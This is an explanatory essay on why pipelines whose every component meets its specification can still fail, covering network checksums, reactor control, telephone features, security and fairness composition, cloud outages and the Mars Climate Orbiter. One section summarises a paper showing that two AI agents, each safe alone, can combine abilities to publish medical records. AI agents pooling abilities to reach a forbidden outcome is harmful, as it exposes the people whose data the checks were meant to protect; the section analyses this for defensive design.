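# How automated pipelines fail when every component works correctly

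## When every part works and the whole still fails

An automated pipeline is a series of steps in which each step's output becomes the next step's input, sometimes with loops back to an earlier step. Examples include payroll systems, power-grid controls, spacecraft landing sequences and chains of AI agents. Each step, or component, may be a program, a trained model, a piece of machinery or a person, and has a specification that states what it should do. When a pipeline produces a bad result, engineers usually look for the component that broke its specification, but sometimes every component met its specification and the result was still wrong. Network designers, safety engineers and sociologists have written about such failures since around 1980.

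*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes an early case that is close to this type but does not quite fit it. A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined several local networks through gateways, computers that pass traffic from one local network to the next. For each packet of data, on each hop between gateways, the sender computed a checksum, a short number derived from the packet's contents, and the receiver computed it again and compared the two. If noise on the line had altered a bit, the numbers would normally differ. The designers chose this check because they assumed that the main threat to the data was corruption during transmission. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network was reliable. They did not realise that nothing protected a packet while it was inside a gateway.

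Then one gateway developed an intermittent fault. While copying data from its input buffer to its output buffer, it swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. The swap happened after the gateway checked the incoming packet and before it computed the checksum for the next hop, so the new checksum matched the damaged data and the next gateway accepted it. At that rate, a 50,000-byte file would have about a one in twenty chance of damage in one passage and about two in five over ten. Programmers repeatedly sent many of an operating system's source files through this gateway, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings of the code and correct them.

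In this incident, each link between gateways was locally correct, meaning that it met its own specification on the inputs it received by carrying each packet over one hop unaltered. The end-to-end requirement, meaning what the pipeline as a whole should achieve, was that a file arrive unchanged, and no automated step tested for that. The failure was silent because the network kept running and its checks kept passing while files went bad. The comparison with old listings was an implicit check, one that people perform in the course of their work although no design document assigns it to them. Saltzer and colleagues call it "the ultimate end-to-end error check". They defend the end-to-end argument, the principle that only the applications at the two ends can fully guarantee a transfer of this sort. The human check also depended on luck, because old listings still existed and the files held source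 code, which people read. If the files had held columns of measurements, a swapped pair of bytes might have gone unnoticed for years.

The MIT incident involved a broken gateway, so it is not a pure case of correct parts producing a wrong whole. Repairing the gateway would have kept the files intact, even though the application programmers' assumption about the network would still have been mistaken. That assumption mattered because it let the gateway's error through, as no other step was responsible for catching mistakes made inside a gateway. In the strict sense, an interaction failure is a breach of the end-to-end requirement that arises from how components combine, even though each one meets its specification. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing every component with one that meets the same specification perfectly. This would have prevented the harm at MIT, but it would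 not prevent an interaction failure, because the original components already met their specifications.

### Component failures and component interactions

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2012) bases a theory of safety on this difference. She distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts stop meeting their requirements, from component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its requirements but their interaction causes a loss. She counts lost money, lost information and failed missions as losses, as well as death and injury.

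*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) gives a clear example from a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of water to the condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. Once, the computer received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low, so it sounded the alarm and held its controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate and the reactor overheated. The relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

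The reactor overheated because the control program followed an instruction that is sensible while a plant is running steadily but dangerous in the minutes after catalyst is added. A flawless version of the program would have done the same thing, and the relief valve worked as intended. The low oil in the gearbox was arguably a fault, but the program's specification provided for faults of exactly that kind, and the oil did not contribute to the overheating.

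Leveson defines "failure" against a component's requirements and the conditions its designers assumed. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody says that the brakes failed. They worked as designed, but they weren't designed to stop the car in so short a distance. Reliability, on this view, is the probability that a component meets its requirements over a given time and under given conditions, and an engineer can estimate it for a single valve. Safety is the absence of losses, and *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) calls it "a system property, not a component property". An engineer can't judge it by looking at the valve alone, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and lethal in another.

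Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the higher pressure does more damage when it does. An operator who departs from the written procedure is, by definition, unreliable, yet such departures have prevented accidents as well as caused them. Leveson and colleagues add that the information needed to tell a good departure from a bad one is usually available only in hindsight.

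Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that interaction accidents, in which the components are "all independently working as designed," are growing in number and importance. She also says that most losses involving software now come from errors in the requirements, with the software doing what its developers intended. For this second claim she cites her own 2012 book and a 1992 study by Lutz, which are decent evidence that requirements errors cause such losses but rather thin evidence that they cause most of them today.

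### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a related idea through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what he called a "normal accident", or "system accident", two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated and bring down part or all of a system. Systems are prone to such accidents when they are complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, components can interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects many others.

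Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) illustrates complexity and tight coupling with examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails the cause is usually obvious. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted. Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived fresh, about two hours into the accident, with saving the rest.

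Three Mile Island was not a pure interaction failure by the test of flawless copies, because replacing the four failed parts with working ones would have prevented it. The two theories differ mainly in that Perrow starts with failures and asks why they combine so badly, while Leveson's category requires no failure. In 2004 Leveson treated the two ideas as the same and credited Perrow with the name for her own kind of accident, but in 2009 she and her colleagues criticised him for assuming that accidents require failures. Part of the difference is over what the word "component" covers. Ladkin's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that Perrow's list of system components includes design, procedures and environment as well as equipment, operators and supplies. If a design can fail, the English reactor did have a failed component. Ladkin would also count the interface between two parts as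 a part.

The sharper disagreement is over whether such accidents are avoidable. Perrow argues that in a complex and tightly coupled system a normal accident will happen eventually, however hard people try, and that society should abandon, shrink or completely redesign the systems in which one could be catastrophic. He never claimed that normal accidents are frequent, and he classes Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), answering a commentary of his, report that he still considered normal accidents inevitable whether or not an organisation follows the practices of the most reliable ones.

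Leveson and colleagues attack the argument in two places. First, they compare Perrow's classification of industries with the record. He puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over sixty years and airliners crash very rarely. Mining and manufacturing, which he rates low, have killed many people. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Perrow's chart is meant to predict system accidents, which he expects to be rare, and he attributes the usual accidents in mines and factories to single components failing. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as dangerous manufacturing that he rated low, but his chart lists them separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. A low accident rate cannot easily refute a claim that an accident will eventually happen, which is also a reason to be wary of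 the claim.

The stronger objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) is that many safety measures make a system simpler. Perrow's pessimism rests on the observation that safety measures add complexity and so create new ways to fail. The paper accepts that this is often true of redundancy, which means duplicating parts or adding backups. But designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or fit connectors that allow only the right cables to join. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident. A ship, in the paper's example, can carry lifeboats without anyone having predicted all the ways it might sink.

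On this point Leveson's side has the better argument, and Perrow comes near to conceding it. He writes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become less so. An accident may be inevitable given a design, but people choose the design. The two sides still disagree about whether people will choose a safer design when it is less efficient. Leveson and colleagues admit that simple, loosely coupled designs often are less efficient, and efficiency is the usual reason for building complex, tightly coupled ones.

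### Was the component correct?

All of this assumes that we can tell whether a component worked correctly, but it is unclear whether a component that followed an incomplete specification did.

For Leveson, the program at the English reactor did not fail, even if its requirements included behaviour that was undesirable in the larger system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), an influential computer science taxonomy, gives the opposite answer. It defines a failure as a departure from correct service, which can happen either because the service breaks its specification or because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Since the taxonomy treats every component as a system in its own right, the program failed by this definition. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 does not settle the matter,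 because it offers three definitions of correctness, as the software firm Squoring quotes it. The reactor program was correct if the word means meeting specified requirements, but incorrect if it means freedom from faults in the specification as well as the code, or meeting users' needs "whether specified or not".

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows why the broader definitions are hard to apply to a single part. When the craft's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been led to believe that such a signal meant touchdown. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* adopts the explanation that the software therefore shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The crash would have been prevented by a rule that the software ignore the legs until the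 craft was almost down, or by a rule that the legs send no signal while unfolding. The missing rule could have gone into either component's specification, and neither specification looked deficient until someone read the two together. Deciding afterwards which component was incorrect therefore mostly means deciding which team should have written the rule.

The narrow definition can excuse too much. A program with an empty specification can never violate it, so the program would count as correct whatever it did. The essay *software failure* observes that most software products have no well-defined specification, so the line between failure and correct operation is often unclear. Calling a component locally correct is informative only if someone had stated beforehand what it should do, in enough detail that it could have fallen short.

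## Why guarantees about the parts do not add up

An assume-guarantee contract is a standard way to specify what a component should output, given stated assumptions about its input. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) uses a version in which a component satisfies its contract if, for every input that meets the assumptions, every output it can produce meets the guarantee. For any other input, the component can produce anything and still be locally correct.

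Contracts let engineers reason about a pipeline one handover at a time, where a handover is the point at which one component's output becomes another's input. Each step i has an assumption Aᵢ and a guarantee Gᵢ. A chain of n steps meets its end-to-end requirement if the first input satisfies A₁, each Gᵢ implies the next assumption Aᵢ₊₁, and the last guarantee Gₙ implies the requirement. Because A₁ holds, step 1 delivers G₁. G₁ implies A₂, so step 2 delivers G₂, and so on to the end. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) calls a statement that serves as one component's guarantee and another's assumption a "bridge formula". If a bridge is missing between two steps, the proof stops there, even if every component keeps its contract.

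Take an invented company that pays its invoices in three automated steps and requires that it never pay the same invoice twice.

| Step | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the mail | Each message contains one legible invoice | Every invoice is on a list at least once, with its amount and a valid supplier number |
| 2. Write payment orders | Each list entry has an amount and a valid supplier number | There is one payment order per list entry, for the same amount |
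| 3. Pay | No two orders are for the same invoice | No two payments are for the same invoice |

G₁ implies A₂, and G₃ is the company's requirement, but G₂ does not imply A₃. Suppose the mail connection drops just after step 1 has listed an invoice. Step 1 then reads the message again and lists the invoice a second time, which "at least once" allows. Step 2 writes two orders, and step 3 carries out each order once, so the company pays the supplier twice. Three programs with no faults would have done the same, so this is an interaction failure in the strict sense. The company could fix it by having step 3 keep a record of the invoice numbers it has paid. It could also have step 1 list each invoice exactly once, because G₁ and G₂ together would then imply A₃.

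After combining the three contracts by formula, an engineer can find the gap only by comparing the result with the contract the company wanted. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the usual rule for combining contracts, which yields the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each component meets its own. For the invoices, the result is a valid contract, but its assumptions exclude any case in which an invoice goes on the list twice. The contract the company wanted has to hold in those cases too. The formal test is whether the combined contract refines the wanted one, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. It fails this test because it assumes too much.

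### Circular assumptions

The proof for a chain starts from an outside input, which a loop may not have. Suppose machine X is guaranteed to keep its output below a limit if machine Y does, and Y is guaranteed to do the same if X does. Both guarantees hold if both outputs stay below the limit, but they also hold if both exceed it, because then neither guarantee's condition is met.

Engineers can often repair the argument by taking time into account. If both outputs start below the limit, and each machine keeps its output below the limit at the next instant as long as the other has done so until now, neither can be the first to exceed it. This reasoning works for guarantees that something bad never happens, because a violation would have to occur at some first moment, but not for guarantees that something good eventually happens. For example, two programs that are each required to reply once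 the other has replied can both wait forever without breaking their contracts.

*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example from telephony. Alice and Bob both use a service called Call ASAP, which waits until both people's phones are free, rings its own subscriber and then rings the other person. If any step fails, it tries again a short time later. Alice and Bob both activate the service to reach each other while Alice is on the phone. When she hangs up, the two copies start at about the same time, each occupies a phone that the other needs, and both fail. They retry at about the same time and fail again, although both phones are idle between attempts. Either copy would succeed if the other briefly stopped using the phones.

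### Telephone features

Call ASAP is a case of what telephone engineers call feature interaction, in which one feature changes how another behaves. *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services* (Kolberg and Magill, 2002) explains the standard example, which involves two different features and three users. User A has call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to a list of numbers that includes C's. User B has call forwarding, which sends all incoming calls to C. When A dials B, the screening service lets the call through because B's number is not on the list. The forwarding service then sends the call to C, connecting A to someone the screening was supposed to block.

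Both features did what their descriptions say. The screening service compared the dialled number with the list, which would be enough in a network where a call always ends at the number dialled. Kolberg and Magill write that interactions most often arise because a new service violates the assumptions of the network or of services already on it. Another cause they give is that competing companies design services independently.

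Their remedy is a quick filter that finds suspicious pairs of services before anyone analyses them in detail. They describe each service by who triggers it, the connection before it acts and the connection afterwards. Forwarding turns "A to B" into "A to C", and screening turns "A to C" into "A to a recorded announcement". One of the filter's six rules flags pairs like this, where the first service's result is the second's starting point. The filter does not determine whether the interaction is harmful, which Zave thinks is often subjective. She stresses that some interactions are useful, for instance when a priority rule lets a newer feature for handling busy lines override an older one.

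One of Zave's examples of harm comes from email. Bob writes to Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address behind an anonymous one. He has also set up an automatic reply saying he is on holiday. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real address, and the automatic reply goes out from there, revealing to Alice who he is.

### Security against leaks

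Researchers who built computers for classified information encountered this problem in the 1980s. They wanted people with different clearances to be able to share a system without anything secret reaching a user cleared only for public material. One formal version of this aim, noninterference, requires that the public outputs stay the same if you delete all the secret inputs. A more general version, deducibility security, requires that someone who sees only the public inputs and outputs can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

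*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Daryl McCullough with showing in 1987 that neither property composes, meaning that systems that have it separately can lack it once connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, states the result for two processes that are each deducibility secure. This matters because different teams usually build different components, and each team would like to verify only its own.

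*Lecture 12, April 24* (UC Davis, 2026) gives an example with three programs, Louie, Dewey and Hughie. Louie and Dewey handle public data and can write to a public output, while Hughie reads a secret bit. Louie and Dewey each send messages to Hughie through a separate buffer that holds one message, and each must wait while its buffer is full. Each of the three programs is secure on its own. Hughie has no output, so it can't leak anything, and Louie and Dewey have no inputs, so they have nothing to leak.

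Once connected, Hughie, Louie and Dewey can leak the secret bit. Louie sends one message, which fills its buffer, and then tries to send a second. When the second has gone through, Louie writes a 0 to the public output. Dewey does the same with its own buffer but writes a 1. If the secret bit is 0, Hughie takes a message from Louie's buffer, and if it is 1, from Dewey's. Only the sender whose buffer Hughie has emptied can continue, so the digit written to the public output matches the secret bit.

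The messages in this example travel only towards Hughie, but a full buffer makes the sender wait, which passes information back. Such feedback is the usual source of trouble. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that connecting systems in one direction generally preserves security properties of this family, while connecting them in a loop generally does not. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. Engineers can't rely on a diagram of the messages to find feedback, because the diagram for Louie, Dewey and Hughie would show no loop.

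McLean also explains why ordinary contracts can't specify secrecy. A contract like those for the invoices sorts individual runs of a system into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but secrecy depends on which other runs were possible. If a system can produce any public output for any secret input, an observer learns nothing about the secret input from the public output. But if we keep only the runs in which the public output repeats the previous secret input, the new system publishes all its secrets, even though every one of its runs was possible in the secure system. So no list of acceptable runs can define secrecy, and methods for combining specifications made of such lists don't apply to it.

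Some security properties do compose. One is McCullough's restrictiveness, on which Brackin and colleagues built their verification tools. But requiring a composable property may mean rejecting harmless systems. For example, the lecture describes a composable property called strong noninterference, which allows secret outputs only in response to secret inputs. A program that copies public data into a secret file violates this property, although it leaks nothing to the public.

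### Fairness

Dwork and Ilvento found the same kind of gap in automated decisions about people in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. The difference between two people's chances may not exceed the distance between them on a scale made for that task.

Suppose a jobs advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for the only advertising slot on a web page. Ann and Ben are equally qualified, so the jobs advertiser fairly bids for each with probability 0.8. They differ in their interest in household goods, so the other advertiser fairly bids for Ann with probability 0.75 and for Ben with probability 0.25. If the household goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.2, and Ben with probability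 (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6. The numbers are invented, but Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for settling ties, some pair of individually fair classifiers becomes unfair when combined in this way.

The theorem establishes only that such classifiers exist, not that most classifiers are like this. As evidence that the problem is real, Dwork and Ilvento cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertisements meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because of high demand for some groups' attention. To fix the problem, Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one of the advertisers at random first and running only that advertiser's classifier. The chances for each task then stay proportional to those its own classifier gives, but fewer advertisements appear.

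Unfairness can also build up when all the components do the same task. Suppose each of five colleges admits one student with probability 0.1 and a slightly better one with probability 0.2, a gap of 0.1. Their chances of getting into at least one college are about 0.41 and 0.67, a gap of 0.26. In this case, at least, the gap across five colleges can't be more than five times the gap at one.

Pipelines in which a second stage chooses among the people the first let through have no such limit. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that, under a group-based definition of fairness, choosing fairly whom to interview and then choosing fairly whom to hire may not be fair overall. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that, for individual fairness, two stages are enough to produce arbitrarily bad results. In the proof, the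 first stage divides everyone into groups and picks a group at random, so everyone has the same chance of being picked. The second stage gives everyone in the chosen group the same score, which is 1 for one particular group and 0 for any other. Two nearly identical people in different groups can then have completely different prospects.

In a more realistic version, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. If the company always puts minority candidates on teams with a better-qualified colleague from the majority, perhaps as a mentor, those candidates rarely win the promotion, even though hiring and promotion each treat similar people alike. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find nothing wrong. Dwork and Ilvento add that such an audit can also find fault with a fair system, because designers can sometimes build one from components that look unfair.

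### Harmless abilities that combine

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a result of this type about AI agents and the tools they use. The framework has a set of abilities and a set of rules by which certain abilities together make others available. A set of abilities counts as safe if applying the rules any number of times never leads to a forbidden ability.

The theorem is that two safe sets of abilities can have an unsafe union, and the smallest example has three abilities and one rule. Suppose one agent can read patients' medical records, another can post to a public website, and the forbidden ability is publishing the records. The rule is that the first two abilities together give the third, so the agents can publish the records together even though neither can alone. This requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, the pair could reach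 only abilities that one of them could already reach alone.

Spera concedes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". The same thing happens in older systems of logic and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied attackers who combine permissions for decades. The paper mainly adds the application to agents, along with an attempt to measure how common joint dependencies are. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the dependencies and two people checked a tenth of the records. Planned repetitions on two other benchmarks had not yet produced results.

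Judging by the 42.6% figure, a map of dependencies that records only single preconditions would often be incomplete. The figure does not measure danger, though. Most joint dependencies are harmless, like those in the paper's example of booking a trip, where finding the best price requires the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

The paper also exaggerates how hard one of its checks is. It classes deciding whether a set of abilities is minimally unsafe (unsafe, but safe if you remove any one ability) as coNP-complete, which would mean that a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Yet the paper contains a fast procedure for working out everything that a set of abilities leads to, and running it once on the whole set and once with each ability left out answers the question. This error doesn't affect the main theorem, and the same procedure can check a whole team of agents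 at once, provided the team's designers know all the rules.

### Differential privacy, where losses add up

Some guarantees do combine predictably. Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any member, usually by adding random noise. An analysis has a privacy loss of at most ε if including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If two analyses of the same data have losses of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the factors multiply, so the combined loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Ten analyses with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, or a factor of about 2.7.

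This works because the guarantee depends little on the rest of the system. It holds whatever else the reader of the statistics knows, and even if an analyst chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first. The noise in each analysis has to be independent, and someone has to keep count of every analysis of the same people. The total can still become too large. A hundred analyses at 0.1 allow a factor of about 22,000, which protects almost nobody, but the people in charge can see the total growing and stop before it gets that high.

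Dwork and colleagues compare this with repeated fair decisions on the same task, where unfairness also grows gradually. This gradual growth does not hold for their hiring pipeline, because a person's result at the second stage depends on who else passed the first.

### Would complete contracts solve the problem?

A defender of contracts could reply, correctly in principle, that all these failures come from contracts that left something out. The invoice contracts lacked a bridge, and the specifications of Louie, Dewey and Hughie did not cover waiting. If the contracts contained every relevant assumption and guarantee, in a form that could also express secrecy and fairness, any missing implication would be visible in them and a computer could search for it.

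But a complete contract may require something that a component can't deliver alone. A contract for call screening that covered forwarding would require that A is never connected to C. The screening service has access only to the number that A dials, and the forwarding happens later, at B's end. To satisfy this contract, engineers would have to redesign both features to exchange information about where a call is going.

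It is also unclear who could write the list of assumptions. Engineers describe components using a model, and if the model leaves out how long a program waits, they can't state an assumption about waiting. Zave points out that features rest on assumptions about technology, which changes after the feature is in use. Kolberg and Magill note that rival companies may not publish specifications, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of services. Twenty services form 190 pairs, but more than a million combinations.

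Sometimes no contract between components could determine the right result. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, a call to Alice should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. If Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stop at Bob's phone, because Alice is at his desk. The settings are identical in both cases, but people chose them for different reasons.

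Dwork and colleagues propose a more modest approach, in which the designers of the first stage choose a family of permitted scoring rules, for example for pay or promotion, and build a selection method that stays fair with every rule in the family. Later teams can switch to any other rule in the family, and the only thing they need to know about the first stage is that this family exists. But Dwork and colleagues note that a manager who sets pay may not know that a program screened the applicants.

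## Mismatched assumptions where one system hands over to another

Cloud computing offers some of the best evidence on how often assumptions clash at a handover, because cloud companies publish reports on their worst outages and open-source projects keep public records of their bugs. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) uses both sources to study cross-system interaction failures, in which an "upstream" system uses a service provided by a "downstream" system, such as file storage, and the interaction fails even though neither system is buggy by its own specification. Separate teams usually maintain the two systems. The definition excludes cases where the downstream system has stopped working or the two systems merely compete for the same hardware.

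Tang and colleagues first read 55 public incident reports, 20 each from Google and Microsoft and 15 from Amazon. They attributed 11 of the incidents, or 20%, to cross-system interactions. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight disrupted services that depended on the one that failed. Companies tend to publish only severe incidents, so the 20% may not hold for all outages. The attribution also rests on judgement, because the reports are often too short to show what happened in the code.

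The researchers then examined the bug records of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. These include Spark and Flink, which process large amounts of data, HDFS, which stores files across many machines, Hive, which organises stored data into tables, and YARN, which allocates computing resources. The researchers drew a random sample of 360 from the 1,428 records of serious problems that named at least two of the systems, and two people labelled each one independently. The sample contained 120 cross-system interaction failures.

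| Kind of interaction | What it covers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reading and writing files, tables and streams | 61 (51%) |
| Management | Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) |
| Control | Scheduling, allocating resources, recovery | 20 (17%) |

Of the 61 data failures, 50 concerned metadata, which is information about the data such as a file's name, a column's type or whether a file is compressed. The other 11 concerned how operations behave. For example, Spark's programmers had wrongly assumed that the numbers identifying messages in Kafka, a system for streaming data, always go up by one. Tables accounted for 35 of the data failures and key-value pairs for none, presumably because such a simple format leaves much less room for mismatched assumptions.

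Of the 39 management failures, 30 involved configuration. In 18 of those 30, one system ignored or overwrote a setting that should have governed how it dealt with the other. Most control failures occurred because one system broke unstated rules about how to call the other. Some were timing faults. For example, Flink repeated a request to YARN every half-second while YARN was still working on it, until thousands of requests had piled up.

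Of the 120 failures, 89 showed up as crashes or something similar, and only three of the data failures produced wrong results. These counts probably make interaction failures look easier to notice than they are. Tang and colleagues point out that users are more likely to report a crash than a silent failure, so the bug records may contain few silent failures.

### Repairs on one side of the handover

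In one of the 120 cases, Spark jobs failed on compressed data because HDFS gives the size of such data as −1, and Spark checked that a file's size was at least zero before reading it. Both choices are defensible, since programmers often use −1 to mean that an ordinary value does not apply, and no file has a negative size. In contract terms, HDFS's guarantee allowed a value that Spark's assumption ruled out.

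Spark's developers fixed the problem by changing one number, so that the check now accepts any size of at least −1. Spark jobs no longer fail there, but the size field still has two meanings, so the next program connected to HDFS may have the same problem or a worse one. For example, a program that added up file sizes without checking them would subtract one byte for each compressed file and continue with a total that was too small.

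Developers changed code in response to 115 of the 120 failures. In 46 of these cases (40%), they only added or adjusted checks or error handling. In the other 69, they changed the interaction itself, but this did not always fully fix the problem. For example, one fix renewed a security token closer to when it was used, which made the token less likely to expire too early but did not rule it out.

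In all but one of the cases, the upstream project made the repair, because its users were the ones affected and changing the downstream system might have broken other programs that relied on the old behaviour. This is reasonable for each project, but it usually protects only one pair of systems and leaves the downstream system's other users exposed. Sixty-eight of the repairs were in "connectors", the modules that a system uses to communicate with one specific other system. Connectors make up less than 5% of the code, so testers have a good idea of where to look.

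### Testing two systems together

Existing tests rarely cover the handover between systems. Tang and colleagues examined Spark's integration tests, which are supposed to check that parts work together, and found that only 6% involved another system. Even those used one fixed version of the other system, which might not be the version a company runs.

The researchers therefore built a tool to test Spark and Hive as a pair. It writes a value through one of three interfaces (two in Spark and one in Hive), reads it back through the same interface or a different one, and repeats this with three storage formats. They ran it on 422 values, 210 valid and 212 deliberately invalid. The tool checks that a valid value comes back unchanged, that the systems reject an invalid value or correct it with a warning, and that every route gives the same result.

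This simple procedure exposed 15 discrepancies, although developers had already fixed many earlier ones between the same two systems. In one, Spark could not read back small whole numbers that it had written. The storage format Avro had converted them to a larger type of number, and the code for reading them lacked the step that converts them back. In another, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error through one of Spark's interfaces but became an empty value through the other. The empty value is arguably more dangerous, because later steps can keep working with it.

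Developers acknowledged nine of the 13 discrepancies that the researchers reported, and confirmed two as bugs. For the rest, they replied that users could avoid the problem by changing a setting. Eight of the 15 discrepancies depended on settings, but one part of Spark alone has more than 350 settings, and few users can know which ones matter for Hive. One would also expect this reply if the discrepancies lie between the systems, since each project's developers can truthfully say that their own software does what it should.

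The experiment shows that mismatches are still easy to find, but not how often these 15 cause harm in practice. The correct result was also easier to define than in many pipelines, because storage should obviously return what someone put into it. A tester checking a system that turns invoices into payment orders needs a description of the correct result, and such descriptions are scarce. Xu and Sun (2024), in *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, a talk co-presented by one of the study's researchers, note that few interfaces between systems have a formal description.

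### Numbers that lose their meaning

The 11 incidents that Tang and colleagues studied include a Google outage in December 2020. It started in the User ID Service, which keeps the unique identifier of every Google account and handles login credentials, according to IT World Canada. An automated system sets the service's resource quota based on its usage. In October, engineers had registered the service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and these reported the service's usage as 0.

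A grace period delayed quota enforcement, so nothing happened at first, according to the incident report quoted in *Google explains the cause of the recent YouTube Gmail outage*. When it ended, the quota system cut the service's allowance. The service failed for 47 minutes, and Gmail and YouTube failed with it. Google's safety checks against unplanned quota changes did not stop this one.

According to Tang and colleagues, the outage happened because the quota system misread a 0 from a deregistered monitor as the service's expected load. If that zero meant only that the monitor had nothing to measure, both components worked correctly and the fault lay in the handover. But Google, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2020), said that the leftover parts "incorrectly reported" the usage, which suggests that one component was wrong. Whether it was depends on what those parts were supposed to output after the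 move, and quite possibly nobody had decided. A separate value for "no reading" would have prevented the outage in either case. If the other ten incidents are as open to interpretation as this one, the 20% figure is a rough estimate.

The best-known mismatch of this sort is probably the one that led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels, and it occasionally had to fire its thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by duration) and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out where the spacecraft was going.

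The program wrote the impulse in pound-force seconds, and the navigation software read it as newton-seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so a firing with an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, was recorded as 10 and read as 10 newton-seconds. The software therefore underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

Each error was small, but NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the craft's lopsided solar panel. The navigators also had trouble detecting the effect because they measured the craft's speed from the shift in its radio signal, which reveals motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They planned for the craft to pass 226 km above Mars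 on its first approach. It could survive down to about 80 km, but the later reconstruction put it at 57 km.

Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one component's error passed through others. The written specification for the file required newton-seconds, so the program that wrote the file was wrong and the navigation software correctly expected metric values. A version of the program that met its specification would have prevented the loss. Tang and colleagues nevertheless call the loss a classic cross-system interaction failure. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, gave a similar impression at first. Its *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss* reports that one team used English units while the other used metric ones, as if both choices had been equally legitimate.

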